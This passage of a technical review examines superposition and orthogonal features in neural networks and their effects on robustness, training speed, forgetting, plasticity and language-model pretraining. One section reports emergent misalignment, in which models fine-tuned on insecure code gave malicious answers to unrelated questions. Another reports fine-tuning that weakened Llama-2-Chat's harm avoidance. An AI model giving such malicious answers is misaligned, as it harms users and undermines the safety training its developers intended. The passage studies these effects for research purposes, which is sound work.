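| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Strong random noise in test images | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Images with altered style | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
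| Corrupted images | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

The gains were large when most of the labels were wrong but only about one or two points under distribution shift. On CIFAR-100, the non-negative outputs lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with correct labels and raised it by 9.6 points when 90 percent of the labels were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how monosemantic a coordinate is by taking the images that activate it and finding the share that belong to the most common class. This share was 1.0 percent for the ordinary outputs, 7.2 percent for the SAE latents and 12.3 percent for the non-negative outputs. It doesn't measure the angles between features. The SAE didn't change the network, so its gains can't be due to less overlap inside the network. A more likely reason is that a classifier has less opportunity to fit wrong labels when few of its inputs are active on each image.

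Fine-tuning results also suggest that requiring outputs to be non-negative reduces overfitting. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of ImageNet-100, with and without this requirement. The requirement lowered accuracy on the training images from 88.5 to 83.6 percent but raised it on new images from 49.2 to 52.9 percent. With the full training set, the gain on new images was only half a percentage point.

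They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers. Fine-tuning can weaken this training. They compared LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the model's weights, with MonoLoRA, a variant that makes the updates sparse. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of movie reviews, the average harm score rose from 4.8 to 7.9 with LoRA but fell to 3.5 with MonoLoRA. MonoLoRA was also more accurate on the reviews, at 94.8 percent compared with 92.8. After fine-tuning on a set of general instructions, however, the harm scores were almost the same, 6.1 with LoRA and 6.0 with MonoLoRA.

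Sparse updates can preserve a model's earlier training in some cases, but these experiments did not make its features orthogonal. They also tested random noise and ordinary requests rather than deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether monosemantic features make a network more robust to such attacks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in a toy model with 40 features and 20 dimensions, where the task was to identify the largest feature. One version represented 20 features separately and dropped the rest, and the other used superposition. The table shows each version's accuracy in percent.

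| Test | Separate features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50 | 58 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 31 | 26 |
| Noisy test inputs | 19 | 16 |

At a fixed width, separating features lowered accuracy by 8 points on clean data and raised it by 3 to 5 points under heavy noise. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how noisy the data are.

They also analyzed two features, x₁ and x₂, in one dimension. The separate code stores only x₁, while the overlapping code stores x₁ − x₂. By their measure of how well a code separates two classes, the overlapping code is better when all labels are correct, and the separate code is at least as good when at least a quarter are wrong. That threshold means little, because the measure divides the distance between the class averages by the product of two standard deviations, so doubling every value of a code would halve its score without making classification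 any harder. They proved that wrong labels reduce the overlapping code's score by at least as large a proportion as the separate code's, and this result doesn't depend on scale.

Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and capacity if superposition is the main reason deliberate attacks work, because a robust network would have to give up the extra features that superposition lets it represent. For example, orthogonal directions would stop the attack described above in the layer with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, but the layer would have to drop 9,000 features.

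A network loses less by dropping features that contribute little. In Elimadi's experiment, dropping a weak feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, whereas dropping a strong one could add up to 36. But small features can matter a lot in classification. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks use fragile patterns because those patterns help predict the label, a network that drops them becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

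## How does enforced orthogonality affect what a network learns later?

Lower accuracy on a first task might be acceptable if separate features made later learning easier. Easier learning can mean that the loss falls faster within one training run, or that the network forgets less of an old task while learning a new one. It can also mean that the network keeps its plasticity, the ability to continue learning, which networks often lose after a long series of tasks. Overlap between features may help with one of these and hurt another.

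### Training speed

In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small student network to imitate a fixed teacher network. The data contain 1,024 sparse features. The i-th feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^a, and the teacher multiplies it by 1/i^b. One student has 1,024 dimensions, one for each feature. Another represents the features in fewer dimensions, such as 512, along fixed random directions that overlap.

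The student without overlap learns each feature at a rate proportional to how often it is active. It therefore learns the common features first, and most of its loss comes from rare features it hasn't reached yet. In the middle of training, its loss falls as 1/t^α, where t is training time and

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

Without overlap, α is about 0.09 for a = 1.1 and b = 0, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training. With overlap, α was about 1 for all the values of a and b tested, so halving the loss takes only twice as much training. The random directions mix common features with rare ones, and the student learns them all in parallel. When the student without overlap had learned about 400 features, the student with overlap was learning all 1,024.

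This advantage is temporary, because the narrower student's loss eventually stops falling while the wider student's loss approaches zero. The comparison also changes more than overlap, since only the overlapping student had a ReLU and a bias, and Chen and colleagues found that the exponent of 1 appears only with both. The gain also depends on the teacher, because if b is 0.5, the formula gives an exponent of 1 for any a and overlap no longer improves it.

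The wider student learns slowly because some features appear less often than others, not because its directions are orthogonal. Taking larger steps for rare features would remove the delay without making any directions overlap. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, adapts its step sizes in roughly this way, but these experiments used plain gradient descent. The tenfold difference may therefore be much smaller in practice.

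Decorrelating a layer's inputs can speed up training for a similar reason. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.1 along the direction in which they differ, so gradient descent learns 19 times faster along the first. Whitening makes the two rates equal.

Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation*, applied this idea to every layer of ResNet-18. A matrix R transforms each layer's inputs z into x = Rz. During training, R changes by

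R ← R − ε⟨(1 − κ)C + κV⟩R,

where C contains the products xᵢxⱼ of different inputs, V contains the values xᵢ² − 1 on its diagonal, ε is a step size and the angle brackets denote an average over examples. Setting κ to 0 only decorrelates the inputs, while setting it to 0.5 also pushes their variances towards 1.

With ordinary training, the network reached its best accuracy on ImageNet, 54.1 percent, after 3.7 hours. With whitening, it reached the same accuracy in 1.5 hours and peaked at 55.2 percent after 2.3 hours, although each pass through the data took 13 percent longer. Whitening did slightly better than decorrelation alone. Whitening did not harm generalization here, perhaps because the network trained on 1.3 million images and whitened only small patches of them.

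The two results are compatible because decorrelated activations can still contain overlapping features, as they do in the pentagon. Neither study measured how fast a network learns when it must keep its features orthogonal in a layer too narrow to hold them all.

### How learning one feature disturbs another

Suppose a later layer computes the output ⟨r, h⟩ from the activations h. If the network makes an error e on an input with activations h′, a gradient step with learning rate η changes r by −ηeh′. The output for an input with activations h then changes by −ηe⟨h, h′⟩. In the pentagon, raising the output for feature 2 by 1 also raises it by 0.31 for features 1 and 3, and lowers it by 0.81 for features 4 and 5. If the directions were orthogonal, the other outputs would not change.

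Overlap causes this disturbance only when the two tasks share weights. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that learns a separate vector for each feature and a separate readout for each task. A gradient step moves a feature's vector only if that feature is active in the new task. Learning a new task therefore does not disturb an old one if the two have no features in common, even if their vectors overlap. Forgetting was worst when old features stayed active in the new task but were useless for it.

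Deeper networks are less protected from forgetting, because their earlier layers use the same weights to produce many features. When Masip and colleagues added layers to the model, it forgot more, and even tasks with different features interfered with each other somewhat.

They then trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder shared between versions of the network saved after each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell. The vectors for those tasks' most important features shrank, but the overlap among them stayed largely stable. Rebuilding the readout to match the changed vectors restored accuracy on the first task but did little for the others. Overlap was higher in a variant where the network had to choose among all the classes. The results come from one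 small network and depend on how well the crosscoder found its features.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, found that overlap matters mainly for weak features. They trained toy networks on a series of tasks, mixing in some old examples, and squeezed the features into a narrow layer, with as few as five dimensions for 50 features. They then fitted an equation for how the length of each feature's vector changes over time. Vectors shrank most when they were both short and heavily overlapping, while long vectors were more stable even with a lot of overlap. The study didn't measure accuracy on old tasks, so it doesn't show how much performance the networks lost.

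These experiments make it plausible that a network whose features were kept orthogonal from the start would forget less, but none of them includes such a network.

### Restricting new learning to unused directions

Several methods reduce forgetting by making the changes to a network's weights orthogonal, rather than its features. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, a 2019 paper, starts from the fact that a small weight change Δ alters the output for an old example by about ⟨g, Δ⟩, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. A change orthogonal to g therefore leaves the output almost the same. The method stores gradients g₁, …, g_N from old tasks, makes them orthogonal to one another, and subtracts their components from each new gradient:

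g_new − Σ (⟨g_new, gᵢ⟩/‖gᵢ‖²) gᵢ.

Storing gradients requires a lot of memory, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out, because each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. At two bytes per entry, 1,000 gradients for a model with a billion weights take up two terabytes.

The protection also holds only near the weights where the gradients were computed. The gradients change as the weights move, and the old data needed to recompute them may no longer be available. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that orthogonal gradient descent resists forgetting in an idealized regime where the gradients barely change, but they found that these changes matter in practice.

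The old outputs stay exactly the same under a stricter condition, which is that each layer's weight change ΔW satisfies ΔWh = 0 for every old input h to that layer. *PLATE* (2026) proves this but notes that enforcing the condition requires the old activations, which are often unavailable.

A four-dimensional layer shows how the free directions run out. Suppose each task has one input, a later layer computes ⟨r, h⟩, and the first four tasks all require an output of 1.

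| Task | Activations h | Part of h outside the old directions | Smallest change in r that shifts the output by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.25 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0) | 1.25 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0, 0.8) | 1.25 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | None | Impossible |

After four tasks, r is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the output for task 5 is 1.25. If task 5 requires an output of 0, the layer cannot learn it without changing an old output. Ordinary gradient descent can learn it, but lowers the output for task 1 from 1 to 0.375 and the outputs for tasks 2 to 4 to 0.125.

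The constraint also blocks useful sharing in this example. Tasks 1 to 4 all use the first coordinate, which might represent "the review is negative" for reviews of films, books, restaurants and hotels. If the network learned its weight for that coordinate from a few misleading film reviews, evidence from the later tasks could correct it, but the constraint prevents this because any correction would change an old output.

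Making features orthogonal would not leave more room for later tasks. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a task that uses 200 features normally takes up 200 dimensions whether or not their directions overlap. If the directions are random, a new feature's direction has on average 80 percent of its squared length in the remaining 800 dimensions. After about 1,000 features, no more can be added without changing old outputs, with or without overlap. An orthogonal layer has to stop there, while a layer with overlap can store more features if small changes to old outputs are acceptable.

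For language models, a common approach builds on LoRA, which trains small added matrices. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced O-LoRA, which adds a new pair of matrices for each task and freezes the earlier ones. If the columns of Bₜ span the subspace for task t, training adds the penalty

Σ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖², summed over all earlier tasks i,

as *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) describes. The penalty is zero only if the new subspace is orthogonal to all the old ones. With 4,096 dimensions and eight columns per task, at most 512 tasks can satisfy it exactly.

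O-LoRA makes the weight updates orthogonal to one another, but this does not guarantee that ΔWh is zero for old activations, so a new update can still affect the output for an old input. InfLoRA comes closer to meeting this condition by making the new subspace orthogonal to the gradients of old tasks, according to *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025). Neither method separates the model's existing features.

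### Plasticity and the collapse of feature rank

A network can remember its old tasks perfectly and still be unable to learn a new one. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) defines plasticity as the fraction of the avoidable loss on a new task that a network removes within a given training budget, averaged over possible tasks.

Networks that lose plasticity often use fewer and fewer directions in activation space. Researchers measure this with the effective rank. Its formula is the one Bereska and colleagues used for the effective number of features, except that pᵢ is the i-th singular value of a matrix of activations divided by the sum of all the singular values. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) followed several types of network through 40 image classification tasks. As performance got worse, effective rank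 fell, and depending on the architecture, more neurons became duplicates of one another or stopped learning. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) links the same decline in effective rank to forgetting.

However, low rank does not reliably indicate lost plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites studies in which feature rank, weight size and the number of inactive neurons were inconsistently related to plasticity, and counterexamples in which these measures were misleading.

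Orthogonal features would not prevent a collapse either. A network that kept only five features, all orthogonal, would have a rank of only 5, while overlapping features can fill every dimension. In the toy networks of Wasilewski and colleagues, sparser features overlapped more but also gave tasks a higher effective rank.

The best evidence that orthogonality helps plasticity concerns weights. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, added the penalty

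λ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²

for every layer except the last. It pushes the rows of the weight matrix W towards being orthogonal, with squared length s. They tested it in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn ten tasks in a row, such as pushing an object, with a million steps for each. Across 20 such sequences, the penalty improved success rates considerably and beat several other methods for preserving plasticity. In a simple navigation task, networks trained with the other methods often got stuck with no successes at all, while those trained with the penalty made progress on almost every goal.

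Both parts of the penalty helped, but making the rows orthogonal helped more than fixing their lengths. The weight matrices also stayed close to full rank. With the other methods, the stable rank (another measure of how many directions a matrix uses) often fell below 10 in layers with 64 neurons. But starting with a low rank didn't always stop a network from learning a task, so rank alone doesn't explain the benefit.

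Enforced orthogonality limits what a network can compute. If every layer has orthogonal weights, the output cannot change quickly as the input changes. Chung and colleagues compensated by giving each neuron a learned scale and offset after the orthogonal layer, which improved networks trained with the orthogonality penalty but made ordinary ones worse. A looser constraint, which applied the penalty only within groups of neurons, lowered performance. The penalty increased running time by 2 to 11 percent.

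Rosseau and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training changes a network's outputs. A small gradient step changes them by −ηKg, where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and K is a matrix that depends on the current weights. Suppose K has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the loss is half the squared error. A step size that removes all the error in the first eigenvector's direction removes only 1 percent in the second's, so halving the error there takes 69 steps. Layers that preserve lengths and angles help keep the eigenvalues similar, so the network can learn in whatever direction the next task requires. In the researchers' experiments, training methods based on this idea matched or beat existing ones. Rosseau and colleagues do not recommend making the eigenvalues exactly equal, because a network has to specialize to learn a task.

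These results do not carry over to orthogonal features. A layer that preserves angles keeps any overlap between features, so two features at 72° in its input are still at 72° in its output. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) pushed activations towards equal variance in all directions, which raised their rank and left fewer neurons inactive, but this result does not carry over to orthogonal features either. None of these studies tests whether orthogonal features preserve plasticity.

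### Overlap and the side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on other tasks. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that overlap between features is the cause. If fine-tuning moves the activations by α along the direction of an insecure-code feature, the reading of another feature j changes by

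α⟨dⱼ, d_insecure⟩,

where the d's are feature directions of length 1. A harmful feature that points in a similar direction therefore becomes stronger, although nothing in the training data calls for it.

They used sparse autoencoders to find latents associated with secure code, insecure code and toxic text in five models. The table shows how similar the code latents were to the toxic ones, and how many misaligned answers each model gave after fine-tuning on each kind of code. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

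| Model | Cosine, secure and toxic | Cosine, insecure and toxic | Misaligned answers, secure | Misaligned answers, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Insecure code was closer to toxic text in every model, and within the Gemma family, greater similarity was associated with more misaligned answers. This pattern did not hold across families. Llama had the highest similarity but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss-20b. Secure code, despite its low similarity to toxic text, also produced 56 misaligned answers in the smallest Gemma model.

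Minegishi and colleagues then removed the half of a mixture of secure and insecure code whose latents were closest to the toxic ones. Misaligned answers from Gemma-2-2B fell from 87 to 57. Removing half at random left 84, and letting another language model choose what to remove left 59. Filtering changes the training data rather than the overlap between features, so it doesn't test whether overlap is the cause. They describe their evidence as mainly correlational and have not yet tested the effect of changing the angles between features.

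Another explanation is that different domains share a feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened latents for misaligned personas, and that these latents helped cause the misaligned behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions that four unrelated domains already shared before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4 percent. Removing them from the weight gradients, rather than the activations, left misalignment at 26.6 percent. Restricting weight updates, as the methods against forgetting do, may therefore fail to prevent this kind of side effect.

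A control experiment by Betley and colleagues also supports the idea of a shared feature. They changed the apparent intent by presenting nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Whether orthogonality would help depends on why "insecure code" and "insult" overlap. If they overlap only because the model has too few dimensions, making them orthogonal would stop one from strengthening the other. But suppose "insecure code" is the sum of "malicious" and "about code", while "insult" is the sum of "malicious" and "rude". If these three parts are orthogonal and equally long, the two sums have a cosine of 0.5. Fine-tuning on insecure code can then strengthen "malicious" directly, even though the three parts are orthogonal.

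No one has tested which of these happens by fine-tuning a language model whose features were orthogonal from the start. Preventing the second kind of spread would mean giving up the shared feature, which may also be useful. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that safe behavior itself depends on directions shared across domains. If so, a model without these directions might have to learn to behave safely in each domain separately.

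## What happens when language models are trained with decorrelated features or orthogonal weights?

Nobody has a full list of a large language model's features, so researchers cannot directly train a model to keep them all orthogonal. They have instead constrained things they can measure, such as neuron activations, the directions in an SAE's dictionary, or the rows of the weight matrices. Some of these constraints barely reduced performance, but constraining one part of a model can leave the overlap between features unchanged or move it to another part.

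### How overlap can survive a constraint

An early attempt at the AI company Anthropic changed the activation function in a transformer's feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted features to line up with individual neurons. They replaced the usual function, GeLU, with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

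The function multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction that grows as that value exceeds the others by more. In a layer with four neurons, it turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1.42, 0, 0, 0). It turns (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same length, into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature that has a neuron to itself keeps 71 percent of its length here, and one spread over all four neurons keeps 25 percent.

With this change alone, models performed about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the disadvantage was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, removed the disadvantage. Across models with about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The difference in loss was usually within 0.01 nats, out of a total of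 1.6 to 3.

The LayerNorm may also have restored the superposition. It divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change in the overall size of the activations. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and a feature sets two of them to 1 and the rest to 0. SoLU shrinks the two values to 0.026. LayerNorm then raises them to 7, compared with about 10 for a feature that has a neuron to itself, so later layers can easily read either kind of feature.

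Elhage and colleagues believe this is at least part of the reason the LayerNorm improved performance. They interpreted the activations before the LayerNorm, where such features are easy to miss. But they had originally added the LayerNorm to fix possible problems with activation scale and training. Some of the initial loss in performance may have come from those problems, so the 30 to 50 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of what superposition contributes.

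To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, evaluators looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons passing this test from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 percent to 42 percent.

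The researchers later became more pessimistic about this test. A neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to several others when weakly active, and SoLU may hide features in those weak activations. SoLU also doesn't separate features in the residual stream, where Elhage and colleagues expect even stronger pressure towards superposition because no activation function favors individual neurons.

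### Penalizing correlated activations

A penalty can also work as its designer intended without making neurons easier to interpret. The essay *Training for Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment with a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. The experimenter compared several changes to training and measured how evenly each neuron's activity was spread over different kinds of context. A neuron that is equally active for animals, verbs and colors counts as highly polysemantic.

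| Change to training | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Neurons judged monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | | 25% |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | About 21.3 | About +15% | 20% |
| Penalty on polysemanticity itself | About 20.3 | About −20% | 35% |
| L1 penalty on activations | About 22.8 | About −5% | Not reported |
| Only the top 10% of neurons may be active | About 20.5 | About −30% | 45% |

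The correlation penalty reduced correlations between neurons by about 40 percent, but it made the neurons more polysemantic and raised the loss by about 0.07 nats. Two uncorrelated neurons can each respond to the same two features, as in the earlier example of directions rotated by 45°. According to the essay, the penalty prevented features from overlapping while each neuron still had to encode several of them. But the pentagon's neurons are also uncorrelated, even though all its features overlap, so the experiment does not show that superposition decreased.

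Limiting the number of active neurons gave the best result, probably because neurons then had to compete. However, about 35 percent of the neurons were never active on the validation data. An SAE trained on this model's activations needed fewer latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the features may still have overlapped. Each configuration had only one training run. The last column covers only 20 neurons per model, so the correlation penalty and the baseline differ by a single neuron.

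In larger models, a penalty described as decorrelation improved preference training. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. They added the penalty

0.0001 ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

to one block of the model, where z contains normalized activations and I is the identity matrix. They tested three models on continuing toxic prompts acceptably, reframing negative thoughts and avoiding sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer met the criteria. The table shows the percentage that did, with ordinary DPO and then with the penalty.

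| Model | Toxicity | Reframing | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

The penalty probably helped by reducing overfitting. With little data, DPO can keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers long after this stops being useful. DeCov, the penalty on correlated neurons in image networks, also reduced overfitting. An L1 penalty, which encourages sparse activations, also beat ordinary DPO in five of the nine comparisons.

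The toxicity test counted overly cautious answers as failures, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a safer model. Performance depended strongly on which block received the penalty, with the middle blocks working best for toxicity and very early ones for reframing.

A more serious problem is that Yan and colleagues measured decorrelation by comparing the activations for different inputs. They justify this with a linear model, in which the comparison works if each input contains a single feature that no other input shares, because each activation vector is then a feature direction. Real texts contain many features and share some of them. For example, two recipes in French should have similar activations even if the directions for "is in French" and "is a recipe" are orthogonal. Pushing apart the activations for different inputs is closer to increasing dispersion, which Li and colleagues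 studied, than to separating features.

In *SAFR*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) compared the representations of tokens within the same text. One penalty discourages overlap between the representations of important tokens and those of other tokens, and another encourages overlap between tokens that attend strongly to each other. An added mask layer learns which tokens are important. They trained a one-layer transformer to classify the sentiment of movie reviews in two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

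| Version | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.21 | 80.14 |
| With the mask layer | 72.56 | 78.43 |
| With the mask layer and both penalties | 72.96 | 78.45 |
| With very strong penalties | 63.01 | Not reported |

Nearly all of the gains and losses in accuracy came from the mask layer. The penalties added 0.40 points on SST-2 and 0.02 on IMDB. Making both penalties a thousand times stronger lowered accuracy on SST-2 by about ten points.

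The penalties did make it easier to see which words the classifier relied on, because a token's capacity became a better sign of its importance. Chang and colleagues calculated capacity with the formula that Scherlis and colleagues use for features, then deleted the 30 percent of tokens with the highest capacity. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 17 points in the model with penalties, 8 points in the model with only the mask layer, and 4 points in the ordinary transformer. However, a word carries many features, and giving the word its own direction does not separate those features.

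### Accuracy and editing with an almost orthogonal dictionary

A more direct test forces a language model to use latents that overlap less. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf worked with Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with 65,536 latents. They first fine-tuned the SAE with the penalty

λ Σ ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩², summed over pairs of latents i and j,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. To save computation, each step covered only 1,024 latents drawn at random. They repeated this with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

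They then froze the latents' directions and placed the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26, so that later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction of that layer's output. At most 20 latents could be active on each token. Finally, they fine-tuned the rest of the model with LoRA on MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 mathematics problems, so that it could adapt to the dictionary.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, did not differ significantly among the four settings. The latents were also about equally easy to interpret. Another language model matched a description of a latent to the right passage 37 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

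To test editing, the researchers found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 problems about men. Whenever the latent for the original name was active, they set it to zero and activated the latent for another name. Trying every combination gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the solution 62.2 percent of the time without the penalty and 74.9 percent with the strictest one. Accuracy on the edited problems did not differ significantly with and without the penalty. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for words beginning with "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

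An edit that successfully inserts a name can also change other parts of the solution. To measure these side effects, Miller and colleagues calculated how much of the original solution remained, using the longest sequence of tokens that appeared in the same order in both versions. They also measured how much the model's use of latents changed, on a scale where 0 means no change.

| Penalty λ | Share of original solution preserved | Change in latents used |
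|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 74.6% | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 73.0% | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.3% | 0.214 |

The weaker penalties made side effects slightly worse, and the strictest one reduced them only a little. The strictest penalty had a clearer benefit for five animal latents, raising the share preserved from 76.1 to 81.9 percent and accuracy after the edit from 62.8 to 72.5 percent. For locations, the text changed about as much as before, but the latents changed less. Edits therefore became more isolated under the strictest penalty, though by less than the improvement in inserting names suggests.

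A second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta, with a different SAE of 14,336 latents. Stricter penalties again made it easier to insert a new name, and the two strictest also made removing the old name more reliable. Accuracy was somewhat lower under the stricter penalties, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the difference was real.

Gemma's stable accuracy shows that the penalty did little harm on this task. It does not show what the model lost by using an SAE, because the model trained without the penalty contained the same kind of SAE, and the researchers did not test a Gemma model fine-tuned in the same way without an SAE. They also fine-tuned and tested the model only on mathematics, which uses a small part of what a language model knows. The edits were easy in one respect, since changing a name in a problem does not change the answer.

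The model trained with the strictest penalty used about a third fewer latents than the one trained without a penalty, so it may have avoided overlap partly by using fewer features. A model may not need the missing features for grade-school mathematics, but it might need them to predict all kinds of text.

Geometry also limits how much the penalty can reduce overlap. With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.02 or more, and the smallest possible average squared cosine between pairs is only 3.5 percent below that of random directions. Like OrtSAE's penalty, this one can therefore do little more than remove the extra overlap that SAE training creates.

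This matters for the theoretical argument in the paper. Miller and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the model's output probabilities after an edit is at most a constant times

(d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²).

Here μ is the average squared overlap between d features, K is the number of active features, σ² is the variance of their values and δ is the size of the edit. For this dictionary, (d − 1)μ is 28.4 with random directions and 27.4 at best, while orthogonal directions would give 0. Choosing better directions than random ones can therefore improve the bound only slightly. The bound also assumes a linear readout, so the actual side effects may be far smaller.

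The penalty applies at only one point in the network, so the layers before and after it can still use overlapping features. The SoLU models could similarly keep superposition in places that nobody inspected.

### Orthogonal weights in pretraining

Researchers can make weights orthogonal from the start of training without knowing the features. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, tested fourteen ways of doing so. They trained language models with 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters on up to 198 billion tokens.

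The strictest constraint requires all rows of a weight matrix W to be orthogonal and have length 1, so that WWᵀ = I. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, this imposes 524,800 conditions on 1,048,576 weights, leaving about half of the degrees of freedom. Hu and colleagues therefore also divided the rows into blocks and required orthogonality only within each block. With blocks of 32 rows, the constraint covers about 3 percent of row pairs.

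In the main comparison, each row also had a learned length, so a block size of 1 imposes no orthogonality and only trains each row's direction and length separately. Comparing it with larger blocks shows the effect of orthogonality. The table gives the loss in nats after training on about 40 tokens per parameter. The baseline uses Muon, a recent optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix approximately orthogonal but leaves the weights unconstrained.

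| Method | 360 million | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, unconstrained weights | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| Block size 1 | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| Block size 8 | 2.463 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Block size 32 | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

The results with a block size of 1 show that the improvement comes from separating direction from length, and that orthogonality takes some of it away. If Hu and colleagues had compared only the first and last rows, orthogonality would have seemed to help. With blocks of 32, loss was higher than with a block size of 1 by 0.0052 nats in the smallest model, 0.0019 in the next and 0.0008 in the largest. The smallest model would need about 5 or 6 percent more training steps to make up the difference.

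Every version with blocks of 128 rows or more did worse than a block size of 1 in both the 360-million and the 1.3-billion-parameter models, and the gap grew with block size. The problem persisted with manifold Muon, a different optimizer designed for the same constraint. Depending on block size and length of training, its loss was 0.026 to 0.142 nats higher than with a block size of 1 in the smallest model, and 0.023 to 0.063 nats higher in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

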